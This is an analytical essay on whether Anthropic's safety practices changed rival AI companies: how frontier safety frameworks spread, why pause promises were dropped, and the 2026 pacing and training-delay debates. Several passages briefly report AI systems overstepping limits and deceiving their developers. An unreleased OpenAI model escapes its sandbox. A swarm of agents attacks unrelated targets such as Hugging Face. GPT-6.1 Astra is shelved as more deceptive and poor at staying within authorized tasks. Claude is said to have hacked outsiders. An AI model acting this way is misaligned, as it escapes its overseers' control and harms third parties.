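Even if Anthropic sped up its rivals, it may have done more good than harm by making them more careful, which is the aim of its "race to the top" strategy. Other AI companies have copied much of what Anthropic published about safety. But governments were also pressing them to be more careful, and some of the strictest promises didn't last.

### How a careful company might change its rivals

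In his November 2026 essay, Amodei describes several ways the race to the top can work. A careful company can publish safety methods for others to adopt. Its practices attract talented people, so competitors have to adopt similar practices to recruit. Customers and journalists may start asking other companies to do the same. Detailed public analyses of a model's risks help governments oversee the whole industry. A law requiring a safety practice is easier to pass when legislators can see that a company has followed the practice and stayed in business.

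Amodei says that many of the people Anthropic hires chose it because of some responsible practice. When they accept, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have given it. He names neither the companies nor the practices, so outsiders can't check the claim.

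Recruitment could also make a rival less careful. Someone who joins Anthropic because of its safety practices is no longer arguing for those practices at a rival. Jan Leike, for example, led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI before he moved to Anthropic in May 2024. Losing such people gives a company more reason to improve its reputation for safety, but leaves it with fewer staff who will insist on real improvements in its practices.

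The safety method that has spread furthest is probably reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published an influential version in 2017. Every major lab has since used it or a method derived from it, largely because it turns a raw language model into a helpful product. ChatGPT depended on it. Companies will copy a safety method that helps them sell products whether or not anyone sets an example, so a better test of Amodei's idea is whether rivals adopt practices that cost them money. Copying a profitable safety method can also speed up the race.

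### Nonprofit nursing homes and their competitors

American nursing homes, some nonprofit and others for-profit, provide evidence from another industry. Many families can't judge the care they are buying. Grabowski and Hirth (2003) found that a larger nonprofit share of the market improved quality in for-profit homes and in the market as a whole. Because nonprofits may settle in places where care is good anyway, the researchers used only differences in nonprofit share that had other causes.

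*What Do Nonprofits Maximize?* (Horwitz and Nichols, 2007) summarizes Hirth's earlier theory of how this could happen. In his theory, nonprofits drive out businesses that charge high prices for poor care, which makes the remaining businesses safer for families who can't judge quality. One way this could work is that such families go to nonprofits, leaving businesses with customers who can judge quality.

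Suppose, with invented numbers, that a home charges $100 a day for each resident. Good care costs the home $80 and poor care $60. Of every 100 families, 60 can't tell the difference, and the other 40 avoid homes that give poor care.

- Without nonprofits, good care earns $20 from each of 100 families, or $2,000 a day. Poor care earns $40 from each of 60 families, or $2,400, so businesses cut quality.
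- If nonprofits attract 30 of the families who can't tell, businesses have 70 left. Good care now earns them $1,400 and poor care $1,200, so they improve.

In this example, businesses improve once nonprofits attract more than 20 of the 100 families, and additional nonprofits don't raise quality further. A 2007 study by Santerre and Vernon also found diminishing returns, according to The Incidental Economist's *For-profit vs. non-profit*. They inferred from how many people used nursing homes that more nonprofits would benefit consumers, but that businesses also helped by keeping prices down.

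The comparison with AI is loose. Poor care harms the customer's own family, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who aren't customers, so AI customers have less reason to reward a careful company. Families can also check whether a home is a nonprofit, but any AI company can call itself safety-focused. Hirth's theory allows for a similar problem, in which profit-seekers register as nonprofits and make the label less informative.

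A nonprofit can raise nonprofits' share of a market by replacing a business or by opening alongside existing ones. The nursing-home result is therefore closer to the founders' preferred comparison than to a comparison with no extra company.

Influence can also run the other way, from for-profits to nonprofits. Horwitz and Nichols found that nonprofit hospitals in areas with many for-profit hospitals were more likely to offer profitable services and less likely to offer unprofitable ones. For-profit hospitals showed no consistent response to the mix of hospitals around them. One explanation is that for-profit hospitals take the most profitable patients, so a nonprofit that once broke even has to find more income. *Competitive Spillovers and Regulatory Exploitation by Skilled Nursing Facilities* (Bowblis, Brunt and Grabowski, 2016) found a similar pattern in nursing home billing. As for-profit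 homes come to dominate a market, both for-profit and nonprofit homes put more patients into Medicare's highest-paid categories.

A careful organization can raise its competitors' standards, but competition can also push it to lower its own. Both seem to have happened with AI companies' safety policies.

### How safety frameworks spread

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then rules. For instance, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft, or pause if it couldn't do so in time.

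| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI publish frameworks or drafts around the Seoul deadline |
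| July 2025 | The European Union publishes a code of practice for general-purpose AI that includes safety frameworks |
| September 2025 | California passes SB 53, which requires large developers to publish frameworks |
| December 2025 | New York passes a similar law, the RAISE Act |

By early 2026, 11 other companies had adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organization. They write that many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

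In its review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) took some of the credit for OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopting broadly similar frameworks, which it wrote they had done "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight.

The order in which companies acted fits Amodei's account of recruitment. OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably competed most directly with Anthropic for safety researchers, and published first. Meta and xAI, which had smaller safety teams and less of a reputation for caution to protect, took more than a year. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had the most capable models and had worried about AI's dangers the longest, so they might have published first anyway.

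### What the other companies copied

The basic form was the easiest part to copy. A company names some dangers, describes how capable a model must be to pose each one, and lists the safeguards it will then need. Some thresholds are also nearly the same. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European law.

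| Danger | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significant help for people with a basic technical background | Meaningful help for novices with a basic technical background |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Significant help for teams such as moderately funded groups with experts | Allows an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat |
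| Cyberattacks | No category | Three tiers |
| Manipulation of people | No category | A category without tiers |
| Loss of control | Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Covered under loss of control |

OpenAI's four categories in this document are weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Companies following the European code have to assess the same four dangers, so by 2026 the code had influenced OpenAI's choice of categories more than Anthropic had.

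OpenAI's original framework covered persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI removed it from the dangers that required testing, and critics objected that this made checking for disinformation voluntary, according to Fortune (2025). The 2026 document covers manipulation again, presumably because the European code requires it. But OpenAI says there that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, and calls its approach exploratory.

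Companies also copied a cautious way of applying the thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons. Two months later OpenAI did the same for its ChatGPT agent, also without clear proof of danger. OpenAI has since made it part of its written policy to treat a model as dangerous when tests can't settle whether it is.

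Rivals also adopted, at first, the promise to stop developing a model if it was too dangerous. OpenAI's 2023 framework ruled out further development of a model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. At the Seoul summit, the sixteen companies pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

Each company sets and applies its own test for when to stop, so its promise to stop is only as strong as that test. An online critic argues in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework's 2025 version is vague about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment". The critic also says that only the cyberattack threshold triggered safeguards against a model with aims of its own, and that OpenAI had not yet worked out what to do about the most dangerous capabilities.

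### Would they have done it anyway?

Anthropic adopted the first framework, but it didn't invent the idea alone. Researchers at the nonprofit METR developed and promoted the proposal in 2023 with Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic. METR had already tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. In its 2026 document, OpenAI credits METR with the proposal for Responsible Scaling Policies and doesn't mention Anthropic in that passage. OpenAI has little reason to credit a competitor, but the credit to METR is accurate. If METR was promoting the idea to several companies, OpenAI might have adopted it even if Anthropic had not existed.

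Governments were also asking for such policies. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish how they would handle increasingly capable models. OpenAI announced in late October that it was writing such a policy, five weeks after Anthropic published its own and a few days before the summit. The timing is consistent with OpenAI following Anthropic or responding to the government.

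Government pressure better explains the later adopters. Of the 11 companies that published safety policies after Anthropic, only OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so before the Seoul summit, and Google DeepMind was only four days ahead of it. The Seoul pledge set the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, as the deadline, and several companies published just before it. But officials in Seoul were asking for something Anthropic and OpenAI had already shown was possible. Anthropic may therefore have influenced companies such as Meta mainly by giving governments a model to work from.

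The same reasoning applies to the laws. Legislators find it easier to require what leading companies already do, and Williams and Freund write that the frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and Europe. But the parts of Anthropic's policy that became law are mainly the least burdensome for companies. California's law mostly requires companies to describe and follow their own policies, and it doesn't set a level of danger at which every company must stop.

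California can also fine a company that breaks its own published framework. This makes a framework harder to ignore, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, and OpenAI did something similar five months later. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. The legal document could therefore be weaker without making OpenAI less careful, as long as OpenAI still follows the Preparedness Framework where the law doesn't require it to.

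The clearest change in practice is in how companies guard against the use of AI to make biological weapons. To meet its own policy, Anthropic built classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic says some other companies have since added similar ones. Classifiers cost money to run and annoy customers by blocking some harmless questions, so adopting them is better evidence of a race to the top than publishing a document.

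Even here, rivals may have been reacting to the same danger rather than to Anthropic. The leading models reached similar levels of biological knowledge at about the same time, and OpenAI had planned since 2023 to add safeguards at that point. OpenAI introduced its safeguards two months after Anthropic did, which is too soon for it to have started from nothing. Anthropic's published research may have helped OpenAI build better classifiers, and releasing a comparable model without any would have been embarrassing. But OpenAI would probably have added some protection in 2025 anyway.

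Anthropic probably led its closest competitors to publish safety frameworks some months earlier than they otherwise would have, and made those frameworks more alike. It affected the rest of the industry less directly. The evidence that rivals copied safeguards is weaker than the evidence that they copied documents, as one would expect, since documents are much easier to produce.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

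The stricter parts of Anthropic's policy became harder to keep as its models improved. On 14 May 2025, the company narrowed the security requirements in its stricter safeguards, so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic explains that its main concern about weapons was many people getting around a model's safeguards, which is more likely to happen through clever prompts than through theft by one of a few employees. The explanation is reasonable, but Anthropic still eased the requirements shortly before it activated the safeguards.

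On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The new version no longer implies that Anthropic will pause whenever it can't keep risks acceptably low. Williams and Freund list several other changes:

- Protection against theft by state-backed hackers became a recommendation for the whole industry instead of a promise by Anthropic.
- Anthropic dropped the threshold for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher, along with the written safety case it required.
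- Radiological and nuclear dangers disappeared from the policy, as did references to cyberattacks.
- Anthropic promised to publish an overall assessment of its models' risks every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it doesn't treat as binding.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Similarly, in the hospital study, nonprofits surrounded by profit-seeking hospitals had to behave more like them to survive.

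Anthropic also had trouble knowing when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low. But the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, and by the time slower laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but such uncertain evidence was unlikely to persuade them.

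The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to resolve that uncertainty in its own favor, because admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced a costly pause. Without the promise to pause, it can report a high risk honestly and carry on. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they came to think the change was better than keeping a promise the company wouldn't follow. They still worry that a report of high risk attracts far less attention than a pause would.

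The original promise also had exceptions. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. In October 2024 it broadened this exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Few people seem to have noticed, and many treated the promise as binding. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

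Version 3.0 still contains some promises that depend on competitors. If no competitor is close to building a highly capable model, Anthropic will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will match their precautions. If a single competitor finds a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but might not delay a model to do so.

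Suppose three companies follow the matching rule, each taking strong precautions only if the other two do. None has an excuse to drop strong precautions if all three start with them, and none has to improve if all three start with weak ones. The old policy allowed the same two outcomes, because it also let Anthropic weaken its precautions if others didn't match them. But Anthropic used to start from strong precautions and now starts from weaker ones, so someone else may have to strengthen precautions first.

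Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead is also unlikely to take effect soon. The leading companies are only months apart, so Anthropic can rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is about to build a similar model.

### Did rivals loosen theirs too?

Rivals had made their safety promises conditional before Anthropic dropped its own. In February 2025, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. Two months later, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, tell the public, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

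Anthropic had broadened its exception in October 2024, before either of them. Competitors can copy a weaker promise as easily as a stronger one, and may do so more quickly. But METR's original proposal had recommended this kind of exception, so the companies may again have been following METR rather than each other.

Critics feared that version 3.0 would make this worse. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their promises without adopting the new reports.

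OpenAI's next published framework, in May 2026, doesn't support this. OpenAI still says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. The framework is looser about models used only internally, which it covers only in some cases, for risks that come from getting around oversight. The document exists to meet legal requirements, so it is a poor guide to what OpenAI would promise voluntarily. Anthropic has also kept changing its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

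The spread of the frameworks has made them difficult to abandon. Companies can weaken their promises, but Californian, New York and European rules require them to keep publishing a framework. The voluntary standard lasted long enough to become law, though the law requires less than the standard did.

### Who moved first in 2026?

Three later cases involve more than published policies. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Although a general release would have brought in much more revenue, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar.

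A week after Anthropic held back its model, OpenAI offered vetted security workers a version of GPT-5.4 adapted for cyber defense. OpenAI had started its program for vetted users in February and must have had the new version nearly ready, so the release may not have been a response to Anthropic. OpenAI restricted only this special version, and the ordinary GPT-5.4 was already on general release. Anthropic was therefore the first company in 2026 to hold back a whole leading model over cyber risks, although OpenAI had the first program for vetted users.

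As early as February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Two graduate students published a model of the same size that August, and OpenAI released its own in November. One company's delay gives others time to prepare only until someone else releases an equivalent model. In October 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users, but companies also limit releases because they are still testing a model or lack the computing power to serve everyone. A competitor's limited release is therefore weak evidence that it copied Anthropic's caution.

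Anthropic's lead is clearer on embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Outside groups such as METR had tested unreleased models for years, but usually for short periods and with much less access. In September 2026 Amodei proposed embedded evaluators for the whole industry and committed Anthropic to having them regardless of what other companies did. The evaluators had started work by November. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, published that autumn, advocated similar steps for other companies.

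This sequence resembles the spread of safety frameworks, in which one company acted and a government then asked the rest to do the same. But advocating a step does not make it a requirement. The value of embedded evaluators will also depend on details that a company can copy or leave out, such as which meetings they attend and whether they can publish their findings without permission.

In October 2026, The Next Web reported that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal reduced the improvement by about a sixth.

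Moonshot may have had little choice of method. It planned to let anyone download the model, and users could then remove a filter that checks its answers. Restoring knowledge that the model never learned is much harder. OpenAI had used a similar approach in August 2025, when it filtered dangerous biological material from the training data of its own downloadable models, and Anthropic published research on such filtering the same month. If Moonshot was following an example, OpenAI's is the closer match. Moonshot could also have been responding to the Chinese government or to fear of how criminals would use its model.

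Moonshot shows that a company can give up some capability for safety without calling itself safety-focused. It is harder to argue that only Anthropic's example keeps other companies careful when a company Anthropic accuses of copying Claude makes that tradeoff. But Moonshot only slowed the growth of its models' hacking skills, so the new model could still do far more damage than the previous one.

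### Nathan Calvin's criticism and Amodei's reply

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who worked for the nonprofit Encode on California's law, argued in October 2026 that Anthropic's actions no longer matched its stated purpose. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Calvin's nine-item list and summarizes Amodei's reply to it.

| Calvin's examples | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|
| Designing its own chips; $500 billion in computing deals; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks; huge spending on computing to speed up AI research | Ordinary business, which predates his call for a slower pace |
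| Dropping the promise to pause; writing a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use of models | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
| A letter to Congress playing down incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders; the remark "you can't do safety from second place"; a draft bill that would override much of state law | Anthropic could have handled these better |

Amodei answered that over the past year Anthropic had done far more to advance safety at the expense of its business than it had done against safety. He cited its support for California's law when AI regulation was unpopular, its strict biological safeguards, the delay to Mythos and its dispute with the Department of War. He also cited its support for limits on chip exports and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Anthropic had also promised 5% of its stock to a fund for the public benefit.

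Mowshowitz agrees that these steps involved sacrifice, though he thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to take several of them. Both lists mostly concern whether Anthropic is sincere. That is a separate question from whether it changed the industry, because rivals may ignore a real sacrifice or copy a step that required little sacrifice.

Of the items on Amodei's list, California's law is the strongest evidence that Anthropic influenced its competitors, because they have to obey it. Anthropic had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. The biological safeguards are also evidence of influence, since some rivals now have similar ones. Export controls are evidence against it, because OpenAI stopped supporting them while Anthropic continued to, according to Mowshowitz.

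The remark about second place is harder to reconcile with Amodei's view that the race to the top also works for companies that aren't leading, though less powerfully. It fits Zarkesh's complaint about people who trust their own company more than its rivals and so justify compromises that keep it ahead. Rivals who consider themselves the responsible ones can reason the same way, so this belief could spread as easily as a safety practice.

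The draft bill conflicted more directly with Anthropic's influence on other companies. The state laws are the most durable result of the safety frameworks, and the bill would have replaced significant parts of those laws with federal rules. Calvin accepted that the federal rules had some good provisions. But he thought they would make it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous model, and that the bill seemed designed to stop states from doing so. Mowshowitz found the bill stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and he wasn't convinced that passing it would have been better than passing nothing.

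## When a safety-focused company slows down, do its rivals follow?

Publishing a safety framework takes little time away from building models, but a company that slows down can lose its place in the race. Slowing down is therefore a harder test of whether a careful company at the frontier can influence the others. A slowdown mainly changes who leads unless rivals slow down too, in which case Anthropic's presence at the frontier could offset some of the speed it has added to the race.

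### Why a rival might relax or hurry

A rival that sees the leader slow down is under less pressure, so it may ease off. Or it may see a chance to take the lead and work harder. Standard race models allow for both responses. In the earlier race between three firms, each with a hazard rate of 10% a year, the expected wait was 3.3 years. The table shows what happens if one firm permanently halves its rate.

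| How the other two respond | Their hazard rate | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| They don't react | 10% each | 4.0 years |
| They ease off (Lee and Wilde's running costs) | 9.6% each | 4.1 years |
| They work harder (Loury's costs, paid at the start) | 10.5% each | 3.9 years |

Both reactions are the reverse of what the same models predict when a new firm joins. The discovery comes later in every case, but a short pause delays it much less than a permanent change does. If one of the three firms stops completely for six weeks and the others don't react, the discovery comes only about two weeks later on average.

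These models leave out the chance to overtake a leader, which matters a lot in AI. A rival will speed up only if it is close enough to get ahead during the pause, has spare chips and staff, and expects a lasting advantage from being first. It will slow down only if it is racing mainly because it fears losing, can see that the leader has slowed down, and expects the slowdown to last.

Rivals might also slow down because the leader has convinced them that the danger is real, or because they wanted to be more careful all along but couldn't risk doing it alone. Many of their employees seem to think the second reason applies. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to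 develop the tools for pacing that acceleration.

### OpenAI's pause and Amodei's first essay

OpenAI was the first company to pause frontier training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had done so and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Because OpenAI was reacting to its own accident, the pause is not evidence that a careful rival had influenced it.

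Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He cited the recent acceleration and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders enough time to check, without halting training. Apart from embedded evaluators, his plan relied on coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments.

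Altman, Musk and Hassabis all agreed within hours to Amodei's call for companies to slow down together, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. He accepted that the shift toward safety would mean giving something up, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). But agreeing in principle was easy, because the companies would all slow down together and Amodei hadn't yet said by how much.

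Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Amodei's essay may have made the decision easier, but failed tests so soon after a public accident were reason enough. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the public got a new flagship only a few weeks later than planned.

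*两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (第一财经, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since said that it also paused the training and evaluation of its strongest models in September and that this hurt its competitive position. This could be a second pause or a continuation of the one in August.

Anthropic, the company most committed to slowing the race, doesn't seem to have slowed down when OpenAI paused. Data it published in December cover unreleased internal models from August, September and November, and the November model was markedly more capable than its best public one, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic may have kept to its existing schedule, so the dates don't show that it hurried to take advantage of the pause.

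### OpenAI publishes its loss curve, and Anthropic replies

On 22 November, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly its models predict unfamiliar text. The data cover 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). In the announcement, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that publishing would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

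Pachocki suggested that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Altman hoped the whole field would agree to such limits. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures.

Anthropic published its chart on 4 December, twelve days after OpenAI. Its chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that he was "responding in kind". This is the clearest case that autumn of one company following another, despite the distrust between them that Zarkesh described. But Anthropic, the safety-focused company, was the one following, and a company gives up far less by publishing a chart than by postponing a model.

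Anthropic objected to using loss as the limit, because loss misses gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for some of OpenAI's older models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

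A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also worried that limiting only pretraining could push labs toward smaller models with heavier, less safe training afterwards. He proposed three other measures: a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

The example is a convincing argument against using loss alone, although Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measurements. Loss is also hard to compare across companies. Each company measures it on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. The companies would need a shared test before they could use one number as a common limit.

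### Anthropic announces a delay

On 30 November, in the second of his two essays, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to safety-related projects. Anthropic says it will wait longer if the work isn't finished in January.

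Anthropic's second commitment is to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving the capabilities of later models. Amodei calls this an experiment, and wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), which shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent those weeks on later training anyway. The strong internal model from November makes this plausible. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose Anthropic if it used the announcement as cover for racing ahead. The transfer of staff is harder to explain as part of a normal training cycle.

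Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading only weeks before, rose about 8% on the news, according to Reuters, cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). A delay that does little financial harm is easier for rivals to match, but it also does less to convince them that Anthropic would give up its position for safety.

OpenAI published a statement the same day. The company proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, to be raised as safety methods improve, and said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. The two companies agree on more than they did a year ago, but OpenAI's statement was probably not a response to Anthropic's delay, since it came out the same day and described a pause OpenAI had already taken.

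It is too early to know whether Anthropic's delay will slow anyone else. To count as slowing down, a rival would have to postpone a training run it could have started, or adopt its own waiting period. Musk and Hassabis endorsed pacing in September, but the main concrete steps so far have come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Why six weeks shrinks to three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that the group's model probably underestimates the delay slightly.

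In the group's model, AI progress depends on computing power and on how efficiently developers use it. Research improves that efficiency, and AI systems do a growing share of the research. Researchers keep finding better methods and testing them on smaller models while a training run is delayed, so a run delayed from November to January starts with better methods. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls the unused improvements an "algorithmic overhang". Developers can therefore make up most of the lost time as soon as they train the delayed model.

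During the delay, the company loses the new model's help with research. If the new model would make research 6% faster than the old one, going without it for 42 days would lose the company about two and a half days of research, close to the group's estimate. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company would lose three weeks. A six-week delay should therefore matter more later, when each new model contributes more to the next.

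The waiting period directly affects that help, and applies to every new frontier model instead of just one. The next table gives Lifland's median estimates for the first two milestones. The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which uses the same group's latest model.

| Wait before each new model can help with research | Delay until AI does all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
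|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

A 14-day wait can cause a delay of more than 14 days, since each model arrives late and researchers must then wait before using it to help develop the next. But the delays don't grow much beyond that, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates assume that the wait continues throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland's figures for the longer wait generously assume that it also applies to every small improvement.

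Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not provide that much time. Häggström (2026) is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h. After reading about the 14 days, he revised the slower speed to 85 km/h.

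Both criticisms are fair if the aim is to delay dangerous AI directly. Lifland sees some value even in the short wait, because it lets a company practice a method that could later be applied to every company, and for longer. The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

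### Spending a lead on safety

A leader can also slow down even if its rivals don't. If it is six months ahead, it can stop for six months and use its best model for safety research, and its rivals will at most have caught up when it resumes. Being ahead would therefore give a careful company time that it wouldn't have in second place.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic is really planning to race to the most capable AI it can control, use its lead for alignment research, and then finish the race. CA23 gives the plan some credit because few people have laid out any complete route to safety. The main practical objection is that Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month.

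The earlier comparisons of loss curves and test scores also suggest a lead of about two months at most. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He uses these gaps to show that six weeks is a substantial sacrifice, but they also show that a leader can give up little time before its rivals catch up. If CA23 is right, the six-week delay would be longer than the entire lead.

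Suppose a leader could build a dangerous system on 1 June and its closest rival could build one on 1 July. If the leader waits, the system arrives on 1 July, and the leader can't delay it further just by waiting. Without the leader, the rival would still have built the system on 1 July, or later if the leader had been pushing it to hurry. Waiting therefore at most cancels out the leader's own effect on the arrival date. But it also gives the leader a month to do safety research on a model close to the dangerous level, which nobody else could have done.

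That month could help a lot if research on the most advanced models is as valuable as Amodei thinks, especially if AI systems can do much of it. Lifland doubts that even a year or two would be enough, with or without AI help. The research also has to reach whoever builds the dangerous system. If the rival ignores it, only the leader's own models become safer.

A company doesn't necessarily have to slow down to do more safety research, because it can take computing power from its customers instead. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on reduces a 75% risk of catastrophe from full-speed development to 51%, and a 25% risk to 14%. Cutting capability research as well lowers the risk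 by at most one more percentage point under the rules Gan tested.

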